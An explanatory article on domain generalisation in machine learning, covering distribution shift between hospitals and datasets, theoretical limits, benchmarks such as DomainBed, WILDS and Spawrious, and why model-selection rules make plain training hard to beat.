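# Domain generalisation: training on some data distributions and testing on unseen ones

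## What domain generalisation asks of a model

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source it has never seen. Each source, or domain, is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, such as one hospital's chest X-rays and their diagnoses. Standard machine learning assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. This assumption often fails because data differ between hospitals, cameras, countries and years, so a model that scores well on held-out data from its training domains can do much worse on other domains.

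In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured such a fall. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals combined and 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

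Much of the gap arises because the network could raise its first score by recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from those two sites, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. The pneumonia network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, neither of which was better than its score in Indiana.

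Zech and colleagues then varied the cause directly by changing the pneumonia rate at each hospital. Their training sets had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana AUCs are imprecise because the data there contain only 39 pneumonia cases, but all four unbalanced training sets showed the same pattern. The link between hospital and disease is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training domains but can weaken or reverse elsewhere.

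Newer networks have the same problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several architectures across public X-ray collections and found that they consistently performed poorly on outside data. The drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the architecture. For microscope images of tissue, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that every large pretrained model tested strongly encoded the medical centre, and attributes errors in cancer type to images of other classes from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), that work predicted the centre with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model. Pretraining can still help. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, found that an adapted pretrained model did better on every external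 dataset than networks they trained from scratch.

### The formal setting

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. Each training domain $i = 1, \dots, d$ has its own joint distribution $P_i(X, Y)$, from which the learner receives $n_i$ labelled examples. The test domain has a further distribution $P_{d+1}(X, Y)$. The aim is a predictor $f$ with a low expected loss there,

$$R_{d+1}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{d+1}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

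where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. During training the learner sees nothing from $P_{d+1}$, neither labels nor inputs. The task itself usually stays fixed. As Wang, Lan and colleagues, in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, point out, coping with classes absent from training is a separate problem, zero-shot learning.

The obvious approach is plain training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all the examples, ignores which domain each came from, and minimises the average loss:

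$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell\big(f(x_{ij}), y_{ij}\big), \qquad n = \sum_{i=1}^{d} n_i.$$

Nothing in this formula refers to domain $d+1$. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, separate the neighbouring problems by the data that the learner has:

| Problem | Data available in training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labelled data from one domain | The same domain |
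| Domain adaptation | Labelled data from domains 1 to d, unlabelled data from d+1 | Domain d+1 |
| Transfer learning | Data from domains 1 to d, labelled data from d+1 | Domain d+1 |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from domains 1 to d | Domain d+1 |

If a hospital can supply a few thousand unlabelled scans before a system goes live, the problem is domain adaptation. If it can also pay radiologists to label some of them, the problem is transfer learning. In domain generalisation, the system has to work at the hospital without first training on any of its scans.

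The setting dates to 2011, when Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied a problem from blood testing in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. A flow cytometer measures several attributes of each cell in a blood sample, and an expert marks the cells of interest, such as lymphocytes, by drawing boundaries on scatter plots. The distribution of these attributes differs somewhat between patients, so each patient is a domain. With 10 labelled patients for training and 25 for testing, their method misclassified 2.29% of the test patients' cells, compared with 2.32% for a classifier trained on the pooled data. The gain was very small, and they presented the experiment only as a proof of concept.

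Their classifier also differs from the modern definition in that it takes two inputs, the cell and the whole unlabelled sample from the new patient, so it can adjust to that patient when it predicts. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore places this approach between domain adaptation and domain generalisation. In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) kept the blood-cell example, defined a domain as a joint distribution over inputs and labels, and looked for features that carry over to new patients without retraining. They objected that domain adaptation has to start again for every patient. Their method assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable across domains or changes smoothly as $P(X)$ changes, an assumption that much later work shares in some form.

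### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X)P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$, and the standard kinds of distribution shift each change one factor of one factorisation and leave the other fixed.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$. Suppose that pneumonia affects 2% of patients under 60 and 10% of older patients everywhere, and that the under-60s make up 80% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another. The overall rates are then 3.6% and 8.4%, but a model that predicts the correct rate for each age group is right at both hospitals. A model too simple to use age, trained at the first hospital, would predict 3.6% for everybody and understate the overall risk at the second by more than half. Muandet and colleagues make the general point that a model that cannot represent $P(Y \mid X)$ exactly will be sensitive to changes in $P(X)$,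 even when $P(Y \mid X)$ never changes.

Label shift changes how common each label is, but not the distribution of inputs within each class. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, an X-ray with the shadow has an 81% chance of showing pneumonia. At Indiana, where the rate is 1.0%, the chance is 7%. The shadow separates sick from healthy equally well at both hospitals, so a ranking measure such as the AUC would not change, but a threshold or probability carried over from one to the other would be badly wrong.

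In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. For example, half the X-rays at one hospital might carry the mark of a portable scanner, which staff take to the sickest patients. Of every 100 marked images, 40 show pneumonia, compared with 5 of every 100 unmarked images. A second hospital uses its portable scanner for routine checks, so 5 of every 100 marked images show pneumonia, compared with 40 of every 100 unmarked ones. Both hospitals have the same share of marked images and the same overall pneumonia rate, 22.5%. A classifier that labels every marked image as pneumonia finds 40 of every 45 cases at the first hospital and 5 of every 45 at the second.

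Real domains mix all of these. In Zech and colleagues' data, most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labelling software also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. The inputs, the label frequencies and, to some extent, the meaning of the label all differed at once.

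### Average case and worst case

Doing well on an unseen domain can mean two different things. Blanchard and colleagues assume that nature draws domains from a common source, a distribution $\mu$ over distributions. First $\mu$ yields a domain, then the domain yields examples, a two-stage model that Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit to earlier work by Baxter. The natural target is then the average error over new draws from $\mu$. The alternative is to name a set of possible domains and minimise the largest error over that set:

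$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_f \; \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R_P(f).$$

The two criteria can rank the same classifiers differently. A classifier that errs on 5% of cases at nine hospitals and 45% at a tenth has a lower average error than one that errs on 12% at all ten (9% against 12%), but a much higher maximum (45% against 12%). Which criterion is right depends on how serious a failure would be and on whether the next hospital resembles a random draw from the same pool as the others.

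For the average case, the number of domains matters separately from the number of examples. Blanchard and colleagues bound the gap between their method's training error and its expected error on a new domain. One part of the bound shrinks as each domain supplies more examples. Another shrinks only as the number of domains $d$ grows, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the training data come from ten hospitals, more scans from each would reduce the first part but not the second.

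### Why an assumption is unavoidable

No amount of training data settles the matter without some premise about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Let $f$ and $g$ be two classifiers with labels 0 and 1 that agree on every input the training domains produce. One responds to shadows on the lungs and the other to the metal token, say, and in the training hospitals the two always coincide. Now take new inputs on which they disagree, and consider two possible test domains with those same inputs: in $P'$ the correct label is always $f(x)$, and in $P''$ it is always $g(x)$. Whatever classifier $h$ the learner produces, its prediction on each input is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, so

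$$\mathrm{err}_{P'}(h) + \mathrm{err}_{P''}(h) = 1.$$

In at least one of them, $h$ does no better than a coin toss. The training data are identical in both cases, and would still be identical with a larger sample from the same hospitals. Another training hospital would help if $f$ and $g$ disagreed on some of its X-rays, as would a reason from outside the data to trust lungs over tokens. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the requirement in terms of invariances, which are relations between features and label that are the same in every domain considered. They say that a method has to assume that some invariance in the training domains extends to the test domain, and that methods differ in which one they assume.

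Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, ask what remains possible when the learner assumes nothing about that relation. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool for rural clinics with little data of their own, built from the records of well-funded research hospitals. They fix a class $\mathcal{F}$ of classifiers and suppose only that some member has error at most $\alpha$ on every training domain. Each training domain rules out the classifiers whose error there exceeds a threshold $\beta$, with $\beta \ge \alpha$, and the survivors form a benchmark set:

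$$\mathcal{F}(\beta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathrm{err}_{P_i}(f) \le \beta \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, d \}.$$

The learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, its classifier $\hat f$ satisfies the following for every distribution $P'$ whatsoever:

$$\mathrm{err}_{P'}(\hat f) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}(\beta)} \mathrm{err}_{P'}(f) + \varepsilon.$$

$\hat f$ must do about as well on the new domain as the worst classifier not ruled out by the training domains. This requirement is weak, but the data alone give no reason to prefer one of the remaining classifiers to another. If the lung classifier and the token classifier both remain, and they err on 6% and 45% of cases at a new clinic, the guarantee is an error rate of at most 45% plus $\varepsilon$. Adding a training hospital that uses no tokens rules out the token classifier and lowers that limit to 6% plus $\varepsilon$.

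Dwork and colleagues also work out how many labelled examples this takes. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. In the worst case, and up to logarithmic factors, the total over all training domains is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot d\,\big(v + \log(1/\delta)\big).$$

The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, $d$, because a bad classifier may fail at only one hospital, and then only data from that hospital can expose it. If the benchmark set may also contain classifiers that fail on a fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains, the factor $d$ becomes $1/\gamma$. With 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma$ at 1%, the factor falls from 1,000 to 100, because a random sample of hospitals is enough to catch classifiers that fail at more than 1% of them. However, more classifiers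 then remain in the set, and the worst of them may perform worse.

Their last main result is that a small labelled sample from the test domain does not reduce the worst-case need for training-domain data at all until the sample reaches roughly $(v + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples. At that size, the learner could do without data from the other hospitals. These results describe the hardest possible cases, and real hospitals may be easier to learn from.

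Stronger guarantees require stronger assumptions. Dwork and colleagues list several from earlier work, including that the distance between the training and test distributions is limited, that the test domain is a mixture of the training domains, that known transformations turn one domain into another, that a causal mechanism stays fixed, and that domains are drawn at random from a common source. The training domains can sometimes provide evidence against such an assumption, but they cannot establish that it will hold for the next domain.

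### From predictors to rewards

The same difficulty arises when a system learns what to aim for. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, whose dynamics determine how its state changes in response to actions. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy; for a language model, the policy is the rule by which it produces responses. A reward function scores the behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to raise the score. Where nobody can write a suitable reward by hand, developers fit a learned reward function to demonstrations or to human comparisons of behaviour. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot taking parcels to a desk beside the only window. A reward for reaching the desk and a reward for reaching the window fit them equally well, just as the lung and token classifiers fitted the same X-rays, but the two rewards favour different behaviour once somebody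 moves the desk. The learned reward must still rank behaviour correctly under new dynamics, new inputs or a newly trained policy, which correspond to the unseen hospital. Unlike in the X-ray example, training can itself produce the shift, because training a policy on the reward changes the behaviour that the reward must score.

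## The benchmarks and what changes between their domains

To measure how well a model transfers to an unseen domain, researchers need labelled data from several domains, including the one held out for the final test. Most standard benchmarks are image collections. In some, the drawing style changes between domains. In others, the change is in the source of the photographs, the location of the camera or the angle of the picture. A high score on one benchmark is evidence that a model can handle that kind of change, but only weak evidence that it can handle the others.

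Six of the best-known datasets are part of DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released for comparing methods under equal conditions. The table gives each dataset's size in DomainBed and the accuracy of plain training on unseen domains. For five of the datasets, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection. For Rotated MNIST, they used a small network.

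| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 10 | 70,000 | 98.0% | 95.6% (0°) | 99.1% (45°) |
| PACS | 4 styles | 7 | 9,991 | 85.7% | 77.9% (cartoon) | 97.8% (photo) |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 5 | 10,729 | 77.4% | 63.3% (LabelMe) | 97.6% (Caltech101) |
| Office-Home | 4 styles | 65 | 15,588 | 67.5% | 53.4% (clip art) | 77.3% (real) |
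| Terra Incognita | 4 camera locations | 10 | 24,788 | 47.2% | 37.6% (L46) | 57.9% (L43) |
| DomainNet | 6 styles | 345 | 586,575 | 41.2% | 12.8% (quick drawings) | 60.6% (real) |

In all six, the images change between domains but the correct label for a given image probably doesn't, so a classifier that recognised the objects would do well in every domain. DomainBed's seventh dataset, Colored MNIST, is the exception because the relationship between colour and label changes between domains.

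### Hiding one domain at a time

The accuracies in the table come from a leave-one-domain-out test. PACS takes its name from its domains (photo, art, cartoon and sketch), and the test on it runs as follows:

1. Hide the sketches. Fine-tune the pretrained network on the labelled photos, art and cartoons, keeping back a fifth of each domain for choosing settings such as the learning rate.
2. Classify the sketches with the finished network. Plain training got 79.1% of them right.
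3. Return to the pretrained network and repeat with the cartoons hidden (77.9%), then the art (88.1%), then the photos (97.8%).
4. Average the four accuracies, which gives 85.7%.

With $K$ domains, and $\hat f_{-k}$ for the network trained on all of them except domain $k$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{acc}_k\big(\hat f_{-k}\big).$$

$K$ different networks contribute to this score, so it evaluates a training procedure rather than any one model. Each domain counts equally, however many images it has.

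Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole experiment three times with new random choices and report a standard error of 0.5 points for the PACS average. That figure covers chance variation in training and would be a misleading guide to accuracy on a fifth style. The accuracies on the four styles have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so if the styles were a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the mean accuracy would be about $9.2/\sqrt{4} = 4.6$ points. Even this is rough, because the styles are not a random sample and any two of the four networks share two of their three training domains.

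### Drawing style and image source

The domains in PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet differ mainly in picture style. Office-Home shows everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. DomainNet adds infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings, and has far more classes. On all three, plain training did best when the hidden domain was photographs, probably partly because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, so that domain was not entirely new to it.

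The average accuracy can hide large differences between domains. On DomainNet the average is 41.2%, but the individual accuracies include 60.6% on photographs, 19.2% on infographics and 12.8% on quick drawings. Averages are also hard to compare between datasets, because random guessing would be right 14% of the time on PACS but only 0.3% of the time on DomainNet. Even the accuracy on quick drawings is more than 40 times that of guessing.

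VLCS contains only photographs, which come from four older collections: VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. Although the style hardly changes, accuracy ranges from 63.3% on LabelMe to 97.6% on Caltech101. Distribution shift does not explain all of this difference, because some collections are harder than others. Caltech101 pictures mostly show one object in the centre of the frame, while LabelMe has many cluttered scenes. The leave-one-domain-out average does not separate the two causes. To do that, one would train another network on labelled LabelMe images and test it on held-out LabelMe images. A score of 65% would mean that the images are hard for any model of this kind, while a score of 90% would mean that the shift was lowering accuracy by about 27 points.

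Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise a more basic objection to the style benchmarks. Anyone who needed a cartoon classifier could collect and label a small set of cartoons, which would be easier than making a photo classifier work on cartoons. They also ask why a network that has seen only photorealistic images should be able to classify cartoons. They add that nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy on a hidden domain, so an 80% score could be close to the limit or far below it.

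The objection is convincing if PACS is used to predict performance in use. It is weaker if PACS is used as a stress test, since the shift is large, the correct labels are rarely in doubt and experiments on 10,000 images take little compute. But researchers risk tuning their methods to this particular shift. A method that gains accuracy on sketches by ignoring texture and colour could lose it on tissue slides, where both can carry diagnostic information. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving scenes from different cities as better tests.

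### Rotation

Rotated MNIST takes MNIST's 70,000 handwritten digits and rotates them by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with one angle per domain, so researchers know exactly what changes. Plain training reaches about 99% accuracy when one of the four middle angles is held out, but 95.6% when 0° is held out and 96.7% when 75° is. A middle angle has training angles on both sides of it, whereas the network has to extrapolate to an angle at either end of the range. Real-world benchmarks rarely let researchers separate interpolation from extrapolation in this way, because domains such as photos, cartoons and sketches have no natural order.

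The same knowledge makes it easy to cheat on the dataset. Randomly rotating the training images gives the network the answer, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule this out for the digit datasets, though they consider prior knowledge fair for datasets whose domains arose naturally. They also criticised the usual way of building the dataset, which rotates the same 1,000 digits to make every domain, because the network is then tested on digits it was trained on at another angle. They instead divided all the digits among the domains, so that no digit appears twice. Accuracy on the dataset is now 98%, which makes it hard to distinguish good methods from ordinary ones.

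### New cameras, hospitals and regions

Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by camera traps at four locations. The locations differ less visibly than photos and sketches do, yet plain training averages only 47.2% on the hidden location, well below its score on PACS. Each camera is fixed, so its pictures share the same background. If one species visits a site more often than others do, the vegetation there predicts the species, but this spurious correlation is useless at the next site. The test is also close to a practical need, since ecologists want to use a classifier with a new camera without first labelling thousands of its pictures.

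*WILDS* (2021), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, collects such problems, with shifts that developers meet when they deploy a system. Its iWildCam dataset has the same task as Terra Incognita but far more cameras, and the test pictures come from cameras not used in training. The number of cameras matters, as the bound of Blanchard and colleagues implies. In a leave-one-domain-out test on Terra Incognita, the network learns from only three locations, which give it little opportunity to find out which features belong to the animal and which to the place.

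Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph-node tissue. The task is to predict whether a patch contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that is absent from training. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so a network can learn a hospital's colours along with the signs of disease. The pathology models described earlier carry the same risk. The objection about cartoons does not apply here. A new hospital could label its own slides, but that takes pathologists' time, and avoiding that work is a large part of why people want a model that transfers.

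FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is a set of satellite images, and the network has to name the kind of building or land use in each one. The test images are several years newer than the training images, and the mix of classes also differs between African and other regions (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023, *Spawrious*). Researchers score FMoW by its worst region as well as by its average, because pooled accuracy can hide a failure in a region with few images.

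A drawback of realistic benchmarks is that several things change between domains at once. If accuracy falls on FMoW, the cause may be newer buildings, a different mix of classes or different image quality, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Such a benchmark can show that a method fails under a shift that matters in practice, but further experiments are needed to find out why.

### Controlled spurious correlations

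Spawrious takes the opposite approach, and fixes the cause in advance. Lynch and colleagues used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, and a captioning model to discard pictures in which it found no dog. Every breed has the same number of images, so an imbalance between classes cannot explain the errors. Half of the benchmark pairs each breed with one usual background in training and moves it to another breed's background for the test. The pairings in the version labelled hard are:

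| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

In the first of the two training domains, 97% of each breed's pictures have the usual background and 3% show a beach. In the second, the shares are 87% and 13%. The beach pictures, and the difference between the two domains, are the only evidence in the data that the background is not part of the breed. A classifier that looks only at the background, and guesses among the four breeds when it sees a beach, would be right on 97.8% of pictures in the first domain and 90.3% in the second. Its training accuracy would be about 94% overall if the domains are the same size, but it would get every test picture wrong.

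The other half of the benchmark links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In its medium version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only in deserts and on mountains during training, while labradors and corgis appear only on dirt and in the jungle. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. In the two training domains combined, a desert background narrows the answer to bulldog or dachshund, and the network has to use the dog's appearance to choose between them. A network that works this way could classify every training picture correctly and still get every test picture wrong.

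A ResNet-50 with plain training failed less completely, but its accuracy was still roughly 15 to 45 points lower on the test domains than on held-out data from the training domains. Lynch and colleagues report 98–99% accuracy on the held-out data for all the methods they tried. On the test domains, plain training scored between 71.3% and 77.5% on the three versions with single pairings, and 83.8%, 53.1% and 58.7% on the easy, medium and hard versions with grouped pairings. The errors also suggest that the backgrounds caused the drop, as intended. In the hard version with single pairings, the most common mistake was to label a dachshund as a labrador, and the test shows dachshunds on snow, the labrador's usual background in training.

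Few benchmarks identify the reason for a failure so clearly, but the size of the gap should be interpreted with care. Lynch and colleagues chose the easy, medium and hard pairings by how well a plainly trained classifier did on them, so low scores for plain training on the hard versions are partly a result of that selection. They have no theory of why some pairings are harder. The benchmark also tests only correlations with backgrounds, and few correlations in real collections reverse as completely as these do.

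### From a video game to real streets

In the usual benchmark for automated driving, researchers train networks on GTAV, a set of labelled frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and test them on three collections of real street scenes: Cityscapes, BDD100k and Mapillary Vistas. The networks perform semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. Researchers train on game frames because people have to outline objects by hand in real photographs, and varied pictures of dangerous situations are expensive to collect.

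The measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, one divides the number of pixels that the network correctly gives to the class by the number that either the network or the true labels give to it:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{true}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{true}|}.$$

If 1,000 pixels show pedestrians and the network marks 1,000 pixels as pedestrians, 600 of them correctly, the union has 1,400 pixels and the IoU is 600/1,400, or 43%. The benchmark averages the IoU over 19 classes and then over the three street collections. This average is a stricter measure than the share of correct pixels because it gives every class equal weight, even though road and sky cover most of a picture.

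Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, used plain training and obtained an average of 24.8% with a ResNet-50 and 30.5% with the larger ResNet-101. When they joined the ResNet-50 to a different segmentation head, the part that turns image features into a label for each pixel, plain training reached 31.5%. Changing the head therefore added almost seven points without any method for domain generalisation, so a comparison between two methods means little unless both use the same network.

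The best results are now much higher. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) compares more than 40 approaches. The highest average is 68.3%, from a large model pretrained on a vast collection of images before it was trained on game frames. The best ResNet-101 with ImageNet pretraining reached 48.0%, less than one point above the leading method of early 2023, so most of the recent progress on this benchmark has come from changing the pretrained model. Results also depend on which synthetic dataset is used for training. Synthia has fewer than half as many images as the game dataset, a different viewpoint and cruder rendering, and the best average from it is about 55%, over 16 classes.

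The real streets may not be entirely unseen. Many of the methods take real photographs, often from ImageNet, and transfer their style to the game frames during training. Schwonberg and Gottschalk accept that this is sensible in practice, but object that it gives those methods an advantage over others and avoids the problem the benchmark is meant to pose. The same doubt applies to models pretrained on web images, which probably include many streets.

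### Training on a single domain

The GTAV test has only one training domain, as do some benchmarks for classification. The learner therefore can't compare domains to detect spurious correlations, so most methods alter the training images in ways that should not change the label.

On the Digits benchmark, networks train on 10,000 MNIST images and are tested on four other collections. Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, list an average accuracy of 49.3% for plain training. This includes 76.9% on USPS, a set of scanned postal digits, and 27.8% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Their method, which creates artificial domains by changing colours, shapes and textures, averages 82.7%. In a later check, the settings they used also scored best on one of the four test collections, so this average may be somewhat inflated.

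Models still generalise much less well across styles than across handwriting. When Heidari and colleagues trained on only the photos in PACS, their method averaged 65.3% on art, cartoons and sketches. Plain training on three styles at a time, in the leave-one-domain-out test, averages 81.7% on the same domains. For DomainNet, the corresponding figures are 28.3% when training on photographs alone and 37.3% when training on five styles. Variety in the training data is probably one reason for these differences, but the single-domain results also come from a smaller network, ResNet-18, which accounts for an unknown part of them. Heidari and colleagues also say that the success of single-domain methods depends partly on luck, because they tend to work on test domains that resemble the altered images and fail on others.

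*Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari and Guo, 2025) relaxes the single-domain setting by giving the learner a text description of the test domain along with the labelled data from its one training domain. Heidari and Guo observe that people who cannot obtain images from the place of deployment can usually describe it, for example as night-time driving in snow. Their method converts the description into a vector with a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and shifts the features of the training images towards that vector. Because the description is information about the test domain, a score obtained with it is not comparable with one from the ordinary single-domain test.

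## How methods are compared, and why plain training is hard to beat

Model selection means choosing a network's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the weight of an extra penalty, and its checkpoint, the point in training at which to take the finished network. In ordinary supervised learning, researchers can easily do this by training networks with several settings and keeping the one that does best on held-out data from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalisation they have no such data, because the test domain is off limits until the final test.

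Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every way of choosing settings relies on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, just as every training method does. They call a method incomplete if it comes without a rule for choosing its settings. Many earlier papers did not explain how they chose theirs, so the choice may have relied on the test data. A researcher who tries 20 settings and reports the highest test accuracy has used the test labels, even without training a network on them.

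### Three selection rules

DomainBed has three rules for model selection. Suppose a researcher has hidden the sketches in PACS and wants to choose among 20 settings.

Under training-domain validation, the researcher pools the fifth of the photos, art and cartoons that was kept out of training, and picks the network with the highest accuracy on that pool. This assumes that training and test examples have similar distributions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a result by Ben-David and colleagues that bounds the error on a test domain by the error on the training domains plus a measure of the distance between the test and training domains. If that distance is large, a low validation error does not guarantee a low test error.

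Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the final test. For each setting, the researcher trains one network without photos, one without art and one without cartoons, and tests each on the domain left out. The researcher then trains a new network on all three domains, using the setting with the best average accuracy. This method treats the domains as draws from a common source, as Blanchard and colleagues did. It takes a lot of computation, and it selects settings for networks trained on two domains, which may not be the best for three.

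In oracle selection, the researcher picks the network that does best on a labelled fifth of the hidden domain, here sketches, and reports its accuracy on the rest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each method 20 of these checks, one per hyperparameter setting, and count only the final checkpoint, so nobody can stop training when test accuracy peaks. They do not accept the result as a valid benchmark score, but it helps show whether any of the 20 settings produced a good network. The result can also be too low, because the other selection rules may choose among more checkpoints.

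### The DomainBed experiment

The first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, from July 2020, compared nine methods on seven datasets. For each method and each hidden domain, they drew 20 settings at random. They ran the whole study three times, each time with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so the error bars include luck in the search for settings as well as in training. In total they trained 45,900 networks. The datasets have 31 domains to hide, so training-domain validation and oracle selection need 31 × 9 × 20 × 3 = 16,740 of these. Leave-one-domain-out validation presumably accounts for most of the rest.

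The table gives each method's accuracy on unseen domains, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | What it does | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | Minimises the average loss | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | Seeks features with the same best classifier in every domain | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
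| Mixup | Blends examples from pairs of domains | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | Practises transfer between training domains | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | Matches whole feature distributions | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | Makes features from different domains hard to tell apart | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | Does the same within each class | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

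With training-domain validation, the best method, CORAL, beat plain training by 0.2 points. No method beat it by more than one point under any of the three rules, and some did clearly worse on individual datasets. On DomainNet, plain training reached 41.2%, while IRM reached 35.7% and Group DRO 33.7%. Those two low scores account for most of the gap between each method's average and that of plain training.

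Plain training also beat the best earlier published averages on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. The margins ranged from 0.8 points on Rotated MNIST to 2.0 on Office-Home. Years of work on specialised methods had apparently produced no advantage over a well-tuned baseline.

The version published in 2021 covers 14 methods and 58,000 networks. Its figures differ slightly, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz again found no gain of more than one point, and none that was statistically significant. RSC, one of the added methods, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but reached 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below plain training in the same runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that they can only show that a method failed to beat plain training under particular conditions, because nobody can prove this in general, and that readers have to judge whether those conditions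 are relevant to them.

### How selection decides the result on Colored MNIST

The choice of rule matters most on Colored MNIST, which divides handwritten digits into two classes and colours each digit red or green. A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that recognises every shape is right 75% of the time in any domain. Colour matches the label for 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third, where the relationship is reversed.

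If the reversed domain is hidden, a classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of the validation data from the other two domains, compared with 75% for one that uses only shape. Combining colour and shape does not help, because colour is more reliable and the best guess follows it whenever the two disagree. Training-domain validation therefore leads to a colour classifier, which is right on 10% of the hidden images.

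The next table covers all three cases. The validation columns give each kind of classifier's theoretical accuracy, assuming the training domains are the same size. The other columns give DomainBed's results.

| Share of hidden images whose colour matches the label | Validation: colour only | Validation: shape only | Plain training, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | Plain training, oracle | IRM, oracle |
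|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 75% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 75% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 10% | 85% | 75% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average | | | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

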